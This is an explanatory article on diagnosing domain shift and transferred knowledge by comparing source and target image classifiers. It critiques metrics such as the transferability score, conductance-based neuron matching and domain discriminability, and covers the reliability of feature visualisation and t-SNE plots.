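# Comparing source and target models to diagnose domain shift and transferred knowledge

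## Transfer learning, domain shift and a model's internal representations

Transfer learning means building one machine-learning model by reusing what another has learned from different data. Engineers use it when labelled examples are scarce or training from scratch would cost too much. The largest AI systems now depend on it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers train a network once on a massive and varied collection of data, then adapt it to particular uses, often by training it further.

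An adapted model's accuracy does not show what the model kept from the original or why it fails on some new inputs. Researchers therefore compare the numbers the two models compute internally, or the numbers one model computes on two sets of data. A small image classifier can illustrate the ideas behind these comparisons.

### Domains, tasks and fine-tuning

*A Visual Analytics Framework for Explaining and Diagnosing Transfer Learning Processes* (Ma, Fan and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definitions of a domain and a task. A domain consists of a space of possible inputs and a probability distribution P(X) over that space. For photographs, the space contains every possible grid of pixel values, and the distribution describes how often each picture occurs. A task consists of a set of labels and a decision rule that assigns a label to each input. A political news site and a sports news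 site can share a task, such as sorting articles into positive and negative, but differ in domain because their writers use different words.

Ma and colleagues moved an image classifier from shop photographs (the source domain) to webcam pictures (the target domain), keeping the task the same. Both sets come from Office-31, a public benchmark with 31 object categories, such as keyboards, phones and file cabinets. According to *Learning the Roots of Visual Domain Shift* (2016), the shop photographs, which come from Amazon, mostly have white backgrounds, while the webcam pictures show objects at low resolution in real settings, with varying light and backgrounds.

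The team trained AlexNet, an early deep network for image recognition, on the shop set of 2,817 images, holding back 15% to check the result. This network, the source model, correctly labelled about 80% of the held-back shop photographs but only about 40% of the webcam pictures. Random guessing among the 31 categories would be right about 3% of the time, so much of what the model had learned also applied to the webcam pictures.

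The researchers adapted the model by fine-tuning. Instead of training from scratch with random weights, they copied the source model's weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets) into a new network and trained it further on labelled webcam pictures, of which they had 795. This fine-tuned network, the target model, did far better than the source model on webcam pictures and slightly worse on shop photographs. Ma and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning replaced some detectors that were useful only for shop images, but the accuracy figures alone are not enough to tell.

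A target model benefits from pretraining partly through feature reuse, which means relying on features that the source model had already learned. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) tested how much of the benefit comes from feature reuse by cutting images into blocks and shuffling them, which destroys the objects but keeps the statistics of the pixel values. The advantage of starting from pretrained weights shrank as the blocks got smaller, as expected if feature reuse contributes to it. Some advantage remained, especially in training speed, and the paper attributes it to low-level statistics of the data.

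### Kinds of shift, and which ones unlabelled data can reveal

Domain shift is the general name for any difference between the source and target distributions. Each labelled example pairs an input X with a label Y, and the probability of a pair factors in two ways: P(X,Y) = P(X)·P(Y|X) = P(Y)·P(X|Y). The common kinds of shift correspond to changes in these factors. Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, give medical cases of each:

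- Covariate shift changes P(X) and leaves P(Y|X) alone. A hospital buys a different scanner, so the images look different, but the same findings still indicate the same disease.
- Label shift changes P(Y) and leaves P(X|Y) alone. A disease becomes more common but looks the same on a scan.
- Concept shift changes P(Y|X). New diagnostic criteria turn a scan that used to count as healthy into a positive case.

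They also list conditional shift, a change in P(X|Y), as when a tumour looks different in another population. These categories overlap. Label shift usually changes P(Y|X) as well; for example, a cough is stronger evidence of pneumonia during an epidemic. Label shift is distinguished by P(X|Y) staying the same. Usage also varies. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) extends "concept shift" to new classes, such as a fox shown to a classifier whose only classes are dog and cat. The move from shop photographs to webcam pictures is mostly covariate shift, since a file cabinet has the same label in both.

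Labels for new data are expensive and often arrive late, so analysts need to know which changes they can detect from the inputs alone. Covariate shift is detectable in principle because it is a change in the inputs. Label shift is detectable indirectly, through its effect on a classifier's predictions. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a pneumonia classifier trained when 0.1% of patients have the disease. For months it flags about 0.1% of X-rays, and then in January it flags 5%. Because the classifier is the same, the jump must come from a change in the X-rays.

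If pneumonia still looks the same on an X-ray, its true rate can be calculated from the classifier's known error rates. Suppose the classifier flags 80% of real cases and 0.02% of healthy patients. At a prevalence of q, it flags a share 0.8q + 0.0002(1 − q) of all patients. Setting this equal to 0.05, the share flagged, gives q ≈ 6.2%. With many classes, the same method solves a system of linear equations built from a confusion matrix, a table of how often the model gives each label to each true class. The method fails if the model cannot tell some classes apart. It also assumes that P(X|Y) is the same in both datasets. Lipton and colleagues note that the problem has no solution without some assumption about what the two datasets have in common.

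Concept shift cannot be detected without labels if the input distribution stays the same. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) shows how severe this problem can be for TabPFN, a pretrained network that classifies rows of a table. The paper's detector briefly retrains the last stage of the network to contradict its original predictions on a new unlabelled batch while staying correct on a labelled reference set. These aims conflict much less when the batch does not resemble the reference data, so an unusually low loss on the reference set signals a shift.

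The researchers then created concept shift in ten datasets by permuting the class labels without changing the inputs. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points, but on nine of the ten, the detector's AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect separation) stayed within 0.03 of its value under no shift. The exception was a dataset on which the sampling procedure had slightly disturbed the inputs. When the team changed the class proportions instead, the AUROC reached 0.92 or more on seven datasets. It stayed near chance on two where the classes look so alike that new proportions barely alter the overall mix of inputs. The team ran only two random seeds per condition, but the result for concept shift would be expected even without the experiment, because a detector that uses only inputs can't detect a change that leaves their distribution the same.

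An analyst can also make the opposite mistake and worry about a visible shift that does no harm. In the same work, a model given census records of men as its reference data predicted income correctly for 82.0% of men and 91.4% of women. On a forest-cover dataset split by elevation, accuracy fell from 90.4% to 6.9%. Both are changes in the inputs, and an analyst could not tell from their size alone which one would reduce accuracy.

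Concept shift can be hard to measure even with labels. The usual measure averages the gap between the source and target labelling rules over the inputs of one domain. Chen and Xia (2026) prove in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that this average can take any value if the target domain contains inputs unlike anything in the source, because the source data do not determine how the source rule would label them. White-background product shots and webcam pictures may well be such a case. Chen and Xia's alternative pairs source inputs with nearby target inputs and compares the labels across each pair. This requires labelled data from both domains and a way to measure how close two inputs are. Pixel values are a poor measure, because two photographs of the same phone can differ in almost every pixel.

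*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) tested methods for detecting domain shift on several datasets. The best approach passed the source and target inputs through a pretrained classifier, which reduced each input to fewer numbers, and then ran a statistical test for a difference between the two sets of numbers.

### Neurons, representations and directions

A neural network computes its answer in stages called layers, each made up of neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function, such as replacing negative values with zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. In the convolutional layers of an image network, a neuron is a small filter that slides across the picture and produces one activation per position. Analysts often keep only the largest activation.

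A layer's representation of an input is the vector of activations it produces for that input. Ma and colleagues' AlexNet had 96 filters in its first layer and 256 in its fifth. If we keep one number per filter, a photograph of a bike becomes a point in a 96-dimensional space at the first layer and in a 256-dimensional space at the fifth.

Features in a network's early layers apply more widely than those in its late layers. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) observed in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* that networks trained on natural images tend to learn similar edge-like filters and colour blobs in their first layer, whatever the dataset. By the last layer, the features are specific to the task. They also found that starting with transferred features, from almost any number of layers, could improve a network's accuracy on new examples even after fine-tuning.

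A single neuron often responds to several unrelated patterns, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more patterns than it has neurons by giving each pattern a direction in activation space, meaning a particular mix of activations across neurons. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but many more at nearly right angles.

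A representation of just two numbers can hold three patterns in this way if their directions are 120 degrees apart. Each pattern's score is the dot product of the representation with that pattern's direction. If only the first pattern is present, the scores are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting negative scores to zero leaves only the first pattern with a nonzero score. If the first two occur together, each scores only 0.5. The scheme therefore works well for patterns that seldom coincide, but neither of the representation's two numbers means anything on its own.

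A sparse autoencoder is a tool for recovering such directions. It is a second, small network that researchers train on representations collected from the first, whose weights stay fixed. Its encoder turns a representation h into a much longer vector z, most of whose entries should be zero. Each entry is a latent, and each latent has its own direction dᵢ. The decoder adds up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its strength, to produce a reconstruction ĥ = Σ zᵢdᵢ (plus a constant). Training minimises

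‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|.

The first term, the reconstruction loss, grows as ĥ gets further from h. The second, the sparsity penalty, grows with the total activity of the latents. Designers usually fix the length of each dᵢ, since otherwise training could lower the penalty just by shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction.

Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a latent most strongly. If they recognise a common pattern, or concept, they give it a name such as "wheel". The name is a guess, and it may fit these inputs better than those that activate the latent less strongly. Two training runs can also produce different dictionaries from the same representations.

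A linear probe is simpler, but the researcher has to choose the concept in advance. To look for wheels, they collect representations of pictures with and without wheels and fit a linear classifier, which scores each picture by w·h + b, where h is the picture's representation. Only w and b change during training. If the probe does well on new pictures, the layer contains information about wheels that a single weighted sum can extract. The network may still not use that information. To find out, the researcher has to change the representation along w and check whether the network's outputs change.

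### The two basic comparisons

The first comparison runs both the shop photographs and the webcam pictures through the source model and records a representation of each image, to show how domain shift affects the model's features. The weights are the same throughout, so neuron 50 performs the same computation on every image, and any difference beyond sampling noise comes from the data. The webcam pictures aren't paired with particular shop photographs, so the comparison is between distributions. An analyst might look for latents that are active more often on webcam pictures, or check whether the representations of bikes from both domains are in the same region of the space.

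The second comparison passes one dataset through two models. Each webcam picture yields one representation from the source model and one from the target model, and the differences between them come from the weights. Neuron 50 in one model may not have the same function as neuron 50 in the other. Separately trained networks have no common numbering, while a fine-tuned network inherits the numbering of its source, though its neurons may change function during training. Methods for this comparison therefore either match the neurons first or use a score that ignores their order. They measure what the models share only on the inputs tested, so two models could have similar representations of shop photographs but different representations of webcam pictures.

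Ma and colleagues' 2020 visual analytics system makes both comparisons. Comparing the source model's response to shop photographs with the target model's response to webcam pictures would change the data and the weights at once, so it would be impossible to tell which caused a difference.

Comparing the source and target models on one dataset is the most direct way to study what was transferred. A feature found in both models does not prove feature reuse, because the target model may not rely on it. To find where domain shift causes failure, a natural first step is to compare one model's representations on two datasets. Labels are then needed to check whether the features that changed between datasets caused the wrong answers.

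The last question is whether reuse is safe, meaning that the adapted model will work in its new setting without unacceptable errors, defects inherited from the source model or loss of safeguards. This is the hardest question to answer, partly because concept shift can occur without changing the model's representations. When the weights are fixed, a representation depends only on the input, so if the distribution of inputs stays the same, the distribution of representations does too, no matter how many of the model's answers have become wrong.

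## Comparing a source and a target model neuron by neuron

The system that Ma and colleagues built for studying fine-tuned networks starts with the accuracy of the source and target models. The analyst picks a class that looks interesting, then inspects the neurons and weights that matter most for that class in each model. The claims about transferred knowledge depend mostly on these later steps, so these steps need the closest checking.

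### Accuracy curves and the transferability score

The opening screen plots each model's accuracy after every epoch (one pass through the training data) on source images, target images and a held-out validation set. A table lists both models' accuracy on each class of target images, the difference between the two, and the labels the model wrongly gave.

The transferability score summarizes the transfer as the target model's best accuracy on the target data minus the source model's best accuracy on the same data. If the source model reached 40% accuracy on the webcam pictures and fine-tuning raised that to 90%, the score would be 0.5.

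A score of 0.5 would show that training on webcam pictures helped, but not that starting from the source model's weights did, because the source model was not trained on any webcam pictures. To measure the benefit of transfer, Ma and colleagues would need a third network, trained from random weights on the same webcam pictures, but they report no such baseline. If that network reached 60%, the source model's weights would account for a gain of 0.3. If it reached 90%, they would account for no gain. The transferability score would be 0.5 in both cases.

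### Layer Conductance and the ranking of neurons

Once the analyst has chosen a class, the system ranks the neurons in each layer by how much they contribute to predictions for that class. This requires an attribution for every neuron on every image. The activation itself is a poor measure, since a neuron can be highly active while lowering the class score or leaving it unchanged. Ma and colleagues use Layer Conductance instead, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) introduced in *How Important Is a Neuron?*

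The method compares the picture x with a baseline x′ that contains no information, such as a black image. It fades the picture in by moving a number α from 0 to 1, so that the input at each stage is x′ + α(x − x′). Each small step changes the neuron's activation y slightly, and the gradient ∂F/∂y gives the effect of such a change on the class score F. Multiplying the two at every step and adding up the products gives the neuron's conductance:

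∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y)(dy/dα) dα.

The original formula also sums over every pixel of the input. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) proved in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* that it equals this simpler expression, which standard software can compute.

The conductances of all the neurons in a layer add up to F(x) − F(x′), the total change in the score. The gradual fade also deals with saturation, where a score has reached a ceiling and no longer reacts to small changes. Suppose a neuron computes y = 2x and the score is min(y, 1), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. At the input itself, y is 2 and the gradient is zero, so multiplying the activation by the gradient gives the neuron no credit. During the first half of the fade, however, y rises from 0 to 1 and takes the score with it. The conductance is therefore 1, which is the whole rise in the score. (Dhamdhere and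 colleagues use this example but print "max" where their numbers require "min".)

Dhamdhere and colleagues checked conductance by removing filters from Inception, a larger image network, on 100 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories. A filter's conductance had a correlation of 0.79 with the drop in the class score when they removed that filter, while plain activation had a correlation of 0.07. Activation times gradient had a higher correlation, 0.92, but they argue that the test favours it because removing filters one at a time is much like computing a gradient. Removing an average of 3.7 high-conductance filters, out of more than 5,000, was enough to change the predicted label.

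In another test, they used each measure to choose a few filters and trained small classifiers on those filters alone. With five filters, the classifiers averaged 69% accuracy over four tasks when the filters were chosen by conductance, 57% when chosen by activation times gradient, and 47% when chosen by activation.

Conductance was thus a well-supported choice, but Ma and colleagues changed how it is calculated for a convolutional filter, which has a separate conductance at each position in the picture. Dhamdhere and colleagues add these values up, while Ma and colleagues take the largest. For example, a filter with a conductance of 0.3 at one position and −0.1 at each of ten others has a total of −0.7, so it lowers the class score overall, but its maximum of 0.3 makes it look like support for the class. The results from removing filters apply to the sum and may not hold for the maximum.

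The ranking uses only target images of the chosen class. For each image, the system ranks all the neurons in a layer by attribution. It then adds up each neuron's ranks over the images and keeps the top 10%, or about ten of the 96 filters in AlexNet's first layer. Using ranks prevents one image with huge attributions from deciding the result. A drawback of the fixed cut-off is that it labels a tenth of the neurons "important" whether two neurons account for nearly all the attribution or it is spread evenly across the layer.

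Computing the attributions, aggregating them and ranking the neurons took about 1.5 hours for the Office-31 images and 3.5 hours for a second case study on digits. Ma and colleagues expect more complex networks to take much longer and suggest analysing only some of the layers.

A faster attribution method, such as DeepLIFT, would also help. DeepLIFT compares each activation with a reference value and needs only one backward pass. On a small digit classifier, Shrikumar and colleagues found that DeepLIFT took about 15 seconds and conductance with ten steps took 564. DeepLIFT also predicted the effect of switching off neurons more accurately than conductance did. However, it can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function, which is a problem when comparing networks. *Model Fusion via Retrofitting* (2025) still offers both DeepLIFT and conductance for deciding which neurons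 to preserve when merging networks.

### Matching neurons and inherited weights

The system runs this ranking on both models with the same target images, then compares their neurons. Each neuron has a vector of attributions, with one entry for each target image of the class. Office-31 has about 26 webcam pictures per class on average, so the vectors are short. The similarity between a source neuron and a target neuron is the cosine of the angle between their vectors a and b, a·b/(‖a‖‖b‖), which is 1 when the two are proportional. A grid shows the results, with darker cells for more similar pairs. Clicking on a neuron shows a picture of what it responds to, along with its five closest matches in the other model.

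Cosine similarity can be high for neurons that behave differently. If one neuron has attributions of 1, 1.2 and 0.8 on three pictures of bikes, and another has 1, 0.8 and 1.2, their cosine similarity is 0.95, even though one goes up when the other goes down and their correlation is −1. This problem is probably common in the convolutional layers. A filter is usually inactive somewhere in the picture, where its conductance is zero, so its maximum conductance is seldom negative, and vectors with only positive entries point in broadly the same direction. Subtracting each neuron's average before computing the cosine would remove this effect.

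The system also selects important weights. For each image, it applies the weights to the activations of the previous layer and marks the connections with the strongest results. It then keeps the connections it marks most often across the class. If one of these weights links neurons n₁ and n₂ in the target model, the system finds the source neurons most similar to n₁ and n₂ and checks whether the weight between them is among the source model's important weights. If it is, a red dot shows that the target weight is inherited.

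A wrong match at either end of a connection can invalidate this test. The strength of a connection also measures how much signal passes through it, not how much it affects the prediction. And since fine-tuning starts from the source model's weights, a weight may survive just because changing it would not have reduced the training loss. A red dot is therefore better evidence that fine-tuning left a connection in place than that the target model needs it.

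### Domain discriminability

The last measure compares the two datasets within the target model to find neurons that behave alike on both. Ma and colleagues adapted it from a distance between domains based on how well a linear classifier can tell their data apart.

The system computes the attribution of each important neuron on every source and target image. It then trains a linear classifier called a support vector machine (SVM) to predict an image's domain from these attributions. The SVM scores an image by u·a + b, where a is now the vector of all the neurons' attributions on that image. Training aims to keep the weights u small while separating the two domains' scores by a fixed margin. The size of a neuron's weight is its domain discriminability. Ma and colleagues treat neurons with weights near zero as domain-invariant and therefore likely to carry shared knowledge.

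This reading fails when neurons are correlated. Suppose k neurons have identical attributions on every image. The SVM's score then depends only on the sum s of their weights, so every way of dividing s among them gives the same predictions. Training favours the equal division because it has the smallest sum of squared weights, s²/k. Each neuron then has weight s/k, so if k is large, all of them look domain-invariant, even if any one of them could separate the domains alone.

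A small example shows how far this can distort a ranking. Suppose neurons A and B both have an attribution of 0 on one shop photograph. On one webcam picture A has 2 and B has 0, and on another A has 0 and B has 8. The SVM must score the shop photograph at −1 or less and both webcam pictures at 1 or more. The smallest weights that achieve this are 1 for A and 0.25 for B, with b = −1.

If we now add nine exact copies of A, then A and its copies each receive a weight of 0.1, while B keeps its weight of 0.25. A's weight was four times B's and is now less than half of B's, although neither neuron has changed.

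B also began with the smaller weight only because its attributions are larger. The published algorithm doesn't put neurons on a common scale, so a neuron can also look domain-invariant because its attributions are large. Testing each neuron individually for how well it separates the domains would avoid both problems.

### Bikes, file cabinets and handwritten digits

In the Office-31 study, the source model had an accuracy of about 0.98 on its own training images. The class table showed that both models recognised bikes and calculators well and differed most on file cabinets and phones. In a two-dimensional plot of the target model's representations, file cabinets overlapped with desktop computers. Unlike bikes, file cabinets did not look much alike in the two domains.

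For bikes, the important neurons in the second layer were largely the same in both models, and many target neurons most closely matched the source neuron with the same number. Even in the seventh layer, the top five neurons were the same. The weights changed more. Most of the important weights between layers 2 and 3 had counterparts in the source model, but far fewer did between layers 6 and 7. Ma and colleagues conclude that the target model kept the early features and recombined them in its later layers.

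For file cabinets, many important weights lacked counterparts even between layers 2 and 3. The team infers that the models diverged earlier for this class and that this caused their accuracy gap. The changed weights may well have improved the target model, but two classes are too few to establish a pattern. A direct test would be to restore the old weights in those layers and check whether accuracy on file cabinets falls.

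The three neurons with the highest domain discriminability scores responded to flat ellipses, which Ma and colleagues link to bike tyres. Shop photographs mostly show bikes from the side, while the webcam pictures show them from various angles. The team concludes that the tyre patterns did not fully transfer. Neuron 173 in the fifth layer, which responded to handlebars and frames, had a low score, so they consider it transferable.

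However, domain discriminability compares two sets of pictures within one model. A tyre detector could transfer unchanged from the source model and still respond differently to tyres seen at an angle. To test for transfer, the analyst would compare the detector with its counterpart in the source model.

The second study used 15,000 photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset as the source domain and 1,500 handwritten digits from MNIST as the target domain. Each model did well on its own domain and relatively poorly on the other. The team examined the digit 8, on which the models' accuracies differed widely. In the first layer, matched neurons responded to slightly different colours. The differences grew in deeper layers. In layer 7, for example, the target model's neuron 245 most resembled the source model's neuron 54. Neuron 37, which responded to long free curves like those in handwriting,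 ranked fifth in the target model but only sixteenth in the source model.

Circle detectors had the lowest domain discriminability. Ma and colleagues infer that the target model reuses the source model's circle detectors for the digit 8. This is plausible, since an 8 is two loops in both print and handwriting. But if several neurons respond to the same circles, they would split the SVM's weight and score low for that reason. The team doesn't report checking for this.

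The team also did not remove any neurons to find out whether the target model relies on its circle detectors. All of the evidence is correlational, showing only that neurons in the two models have similar attributions or that one neuron has similar attributions in both domains. The team could test reliance directly by fixing the circle detectors at their baseline values and measuring accuracy on 8s, as long as it did the same with an equal number of randomly chosen neurons for comparison.

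Ma and colleagues evaluated the system by interviewing two machine-learning practitioners, in sessions of about 1.5 hours and one hour. Both liked the workflow. One valued finding matching neurons without switching between activation maps, and the other suggested that the results could help decide which existing labelled data to reuse. They asked for support for other types of network and for comparisons among several models. The interviews are evidence that specialists find the system useful, but neither practitioner had to diagnose a transfer whose correct explanation was already known.

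### Pictures of what a neuron responds to

Descriptions such as "flat ellipses" and "handlebars" depend on feature visualisation, which makes a synthetic image that strongly activates a chosen neuron. The process starts from random noise, computes how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, and adjusts the pixels to increase it. It repeats these adjustments many times while the network's weights stay fixed.

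*Probing the Probes* (2025) notes that the plain version often produces fine-grained noise. Chris Olah and colleagues published the most widely used remedy in 2017. According to *DORA* (2022), their method adjusts the image's frequencies instead of its pixels, and shifts, rotates or rescales the image before each step. A pattern then remains only if it still activates the neuron after small movements. The pictures are much easier to recognise, but their appearance depends partly on these design choices.

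Szabó, Katona and colleagues (2020) used this method in *Visualizing Transfer Learning* to follow neurons through fine-tuning. They started from an Inception network trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it separately on faces, flowers, and breeds of cats and dogs. They produced about 30,000 images covering the network's 7,280 channels (also called filters).

Patterns typical of faces appeared after training on only 100 to 600 face pictures. Some of the new face detectors seemed to be slightly adjusted versions of detectors for parts of animal faces. The earliest layers mostly changed which colours they responded to best and kept their patterns. *An analysis of the transfer learning of convolutional neural networks* (2020) likewise found that fine-tuning on paintings changed the early layers only slightly.

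On the small flower and animal datasets, Szabó and colleagues often could not tell apart the pictures produced by many of the higher-layer channels. They think this reflects real redundancy, not just a fault of the visualisation method. The webcam set is even smaller than the flower set, which has 1,360 images, so Ma and colleagues' target model could well contain near-duplicate neurons that distort domain discriminability.

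Szabó and colleagues also warn that people tend to make up stories when pictures are ambiguous, and that claims based on such pictures need quantitative follow-up. For example, in one of their own experiments, they used a separate face-generating network to restrict the synthetic images to realistic faces. Some features that appeared consistently over repeated runs, such as the person's gender, could still be artefacts of the process.

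*Neural Supervised Domain Adaptation by Augmenting Pre-trained Models with Random Units* (2021) used a similar method for text. It tracked the ten words that most strongly activated each neuron as a model trained on news adapted to social media. Using real words avoids the artefacts of synthetic images, but ten extreme examples are still little evidence of how a neuron responds to ordinary text.

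### How far to trust the pictures

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested Olah and colleagues' method on people in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw reference images for a filter in Inception, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% with real photographs that activated the filter, compared with 50% for guessing.

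The synthetic images therefore contained useful information, but less than ordinary photographs did. The test was also easy, because the researchers chose photographs with the highest and lowest activations.

One argument for synthetic images is that they can isolate what causes a neuron to respond. Dog eyes usually appear with dog faces, so real photographs may not reveal which of the two matters. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) tested this argument by showing participants two copies of a photograph, each with a patch covering a different part, and asking which copy activated a neuron more. Synthetic images gave them no substantial advantage over alternatives such as real photographs, which led to correct answers 66% to 67% of the time.

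Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) argued in *Don't trust your eyes* that a network may process a synthetic image differently from a real one. They showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its feature visualisations show arbitrary patterns while its accuracy barely changes.

They then examined an unaltered Inception network. For each class, they made a synthetic image that strongly activated the class's output neuron and compared its activations in earlier layers with those of real photographs. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is that between photographs of different classes. Synthetic images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, where a synthetic cat was about as similar to real cats as to real flowers or pizzas. Similarity rose only in the last third. The test covered only output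 neurons, so it does not show how well the method works for hidden neurons such as those in Ma and colleagues' study.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing which inputs activate a neuron most and least is not, in general, enough to predict its activation on other inputs. For example, two neurons may both respond most strongly to the same picture of a wheel, even though one also responds to plates and coins and the other responds to nothing else. The picture that activates a neuron most can therefore stay the same after fine-tuning while the neuron's responses to ordinary photographs change.

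The proof rules out a guarantee for neural networks in general, but it doesn't establish how often the pictures mislead in practice. The 82% accuracy in Borowski and colleagues' experiment shows that the pictures are far from useless. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using them together with real examples to explore and form hypotheses, but not to confirm them. The picture of neuron 173 is therefore a reason to test whether the neuron detects handlebars.

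Newer methods try to keep synthetic images closer to real ones. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) introduced MACO, which fixes the strength of each frequency and adjusts only how the frequencies line up. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) goes further by requiring the synthetic image to produce activations distributed like those of real reference images.

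They made images for ImageNet classes and checked whether ResNet50, the network they were visualising, assigned them to the intended class. It did so for 21% of the images from the 2017 method, 29% from MACO and 99.9% from VITAL. A separate image model recognised 67% of the VITAL images, close to its 69% for real photographs. Participants in a 58-person study also found VITAL's images easier to interpret.

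Görgün and colleagues suggest using VITAL to study what neurons encode after knowledge transfer, but they have not yet done so. They also do not report the layer-by-layer comparison that Geirhos and colleagues proposed. VITAL would probably do well on it, since its images are designed to produce activations like those of real images.

For a hidden neuron, VITAL takes its reference images from the real image patches that activate the neuron most. An analyst could simply compare these top patches between the source and target models. The study of paintings did something similar by counting how many of a channel's top 100 training images stayed in the top 100 after fine-tuning. The overlap seemed to be smaller for channels whose synthetic pictures changed more.

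## Two-dimensional plots that show where domains differ

Comparing models neuron by neuron shows a few neurons in detail but gives no overview of a layer. Analysts often get that overview from a scatterplot in which each point is an input and nearby points have similar representations. Ma and colleagues' system includes such a plot, where the target model's points for file cabinets overlapped with those for desktop computers.

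### How a layer becomes a scatterplot

To compare shop photographs with webcam pictures, the analyst puts one layer's representations of both sets in a single table. A dimensionality-reduction method then reduces each image's representation to two coordinates, which the analyst plots as a point coloured by domain.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the two perpendicular directions along which the representations vary most and plots each image's position along them. The plot omits directions with less variation, even if one of them separates the domains perfectly. Multidimensional scaling (MDS) places the points so that distances in the plot match the original distances as closely as possible.

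A third method, t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), concentrates on each point's neighbours. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, give the formulas. The method first converts the distances between representations into affinities. The affinity of image i for image j is

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖²/2σᵢ²),

where the sum runs over all images except i. An image's affinities for the others add up to 1 and fall off quickly with distance. The scale σᵢ sets how far the neighbourhood of image i reaches. The analyst chooses a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each image should have, and the algorithm finds the σᵢ that gives it. Averaging the two directions and dividing by the number of images gives one affinity pᵢⱼ per pair.

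Pairs of points on the page also have affinities, qᵢⱼ, which are proportional to 1/(1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²). Starting from an initial layout, the algorithm moves the points to reduce

Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ).

A pair with a high p and a low q, meaning close neighbours plotted far apart, adds a lot to this sum. A pair with p near zero adds almost nothing directly, whether its points are 5 or 50 centimetres apart on the page. The plot therefore shows which images are neighbours much more reliably than it shows how far apart the others are.

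UMAP (2018) is also designed to keep neighbouring points together. It links each point to its nearest neighbours in a graph, then arranges the points on the page so that their neighbour graph there matches the original (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026, *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*).

If the two colours mix, many images have close neighbours from the other domain, so the layer represents the domains in similar ways. Most images have neighbours only from their own domain if the colours form separate clusters. Two domains can overlap even when their classes are mismatched, so colouring the points by class as well shows whether webcam bikes are near shop bikes or near something else.

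Comparing two models requires a plot for each, but positions in one t-SNE plot have no fixed relation to positions in another. t-SNE uses only the distances between points, so a rotated or mirrored plot is an equally good solution. An analyst should therefore compare which images are neighbours in each plot, not where they appear. *Emblaze* (2022) is an interactive tool for comparing embedding spaces, such as the representations that two models produce for the same inputs.

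### Misleading sizes, gaps and outliers

The size of a cluster in a t-SNE plot is a poor measure of how varied its members are. Suppose webcam pictures form a cluster just like the shop photographs' but with every distance ten times as large, and the two clusters are far apart. The algorithm sets σᵢ ten times as large for the webcam pictures, which gives them the same affinities as the shop photographs. Both clusters then have the same target layout, so the plot doesn't show that the webcam pictures are more varied.

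Gaps in a plot can also mislead. For example, among two shop photographs and two webcam pictures, images from the same domain might be a distance of 1 apart and images from different domains 2 apart, so the squared distances are 1 and 4. If each image also has some peculiarity unrelated to any other image's, and this adds 100 to every squared distance, the distances become √101 ≈ 10.05 and √104 ≈ 10.20. Images from different domains are then only 1.5% further apart than images from the same domain.

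Adding 100 to every squared distance does not change the t-SNE plot, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the affinity formula by the same factor, exp(−100/2σᵢ²), which cancels. But the silhouette score, a standard measure of separation, falls here from 0.5 to about 0.015. The score equals (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is an image's average distance to its own group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group.

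Bergam and colleagues prove that, for any clustered dataset, they can construct another with arbitrarily weak clusters and exactly the same possible t-SNE plots at every perplexity. In their demonstration on measurements of 2,638 single cells, the real data and the weakly clustered "impostor" gave nearly indistinguishable plots.

This property can be useful, since it may filter out noise that affects all the images. In the four-image example, the plot correctly shows that the domains differ, but it does not show that the difference is tiny compared with the variation within each domain.

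The method is also unstable when distances are nearly equal. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 points that were all the same distance apart and changed the squared distances by about 1%. Different changes produced very different plots, some with clear clusters. UMAP was also unstable on these points. The researchers chose the changes deliberately, so ordinary noise is less likely to have such an effect. However, many high-dimensional datasets have nearly equal distances.

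Adding even one point can destroy the clusters in a t-SNE plot. In one experiment, researchers drew 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, then added a point at the overall average. In so many dimensions, most pairs of points lie in nearly perpendicular directions from the average, so two points at distance r from it are about 1.4r apart. The new point was therefore the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and much of the affinity that had held each group together shifted to it. PCA still showed both groups. UMAP was less sensitive to a single added point, though adding several could change its clusters considerably.

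The way t-SNE treats outliers is a more direct problem for diagnosing domain shift, because a few target inputs may be unlike anything in the source data. Each image's affinities add up to 1 however far away the other images are, so even an extreme outlier has "neighbours", and t-SNE places it near them. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the rest, while PCA kept most of them apart.

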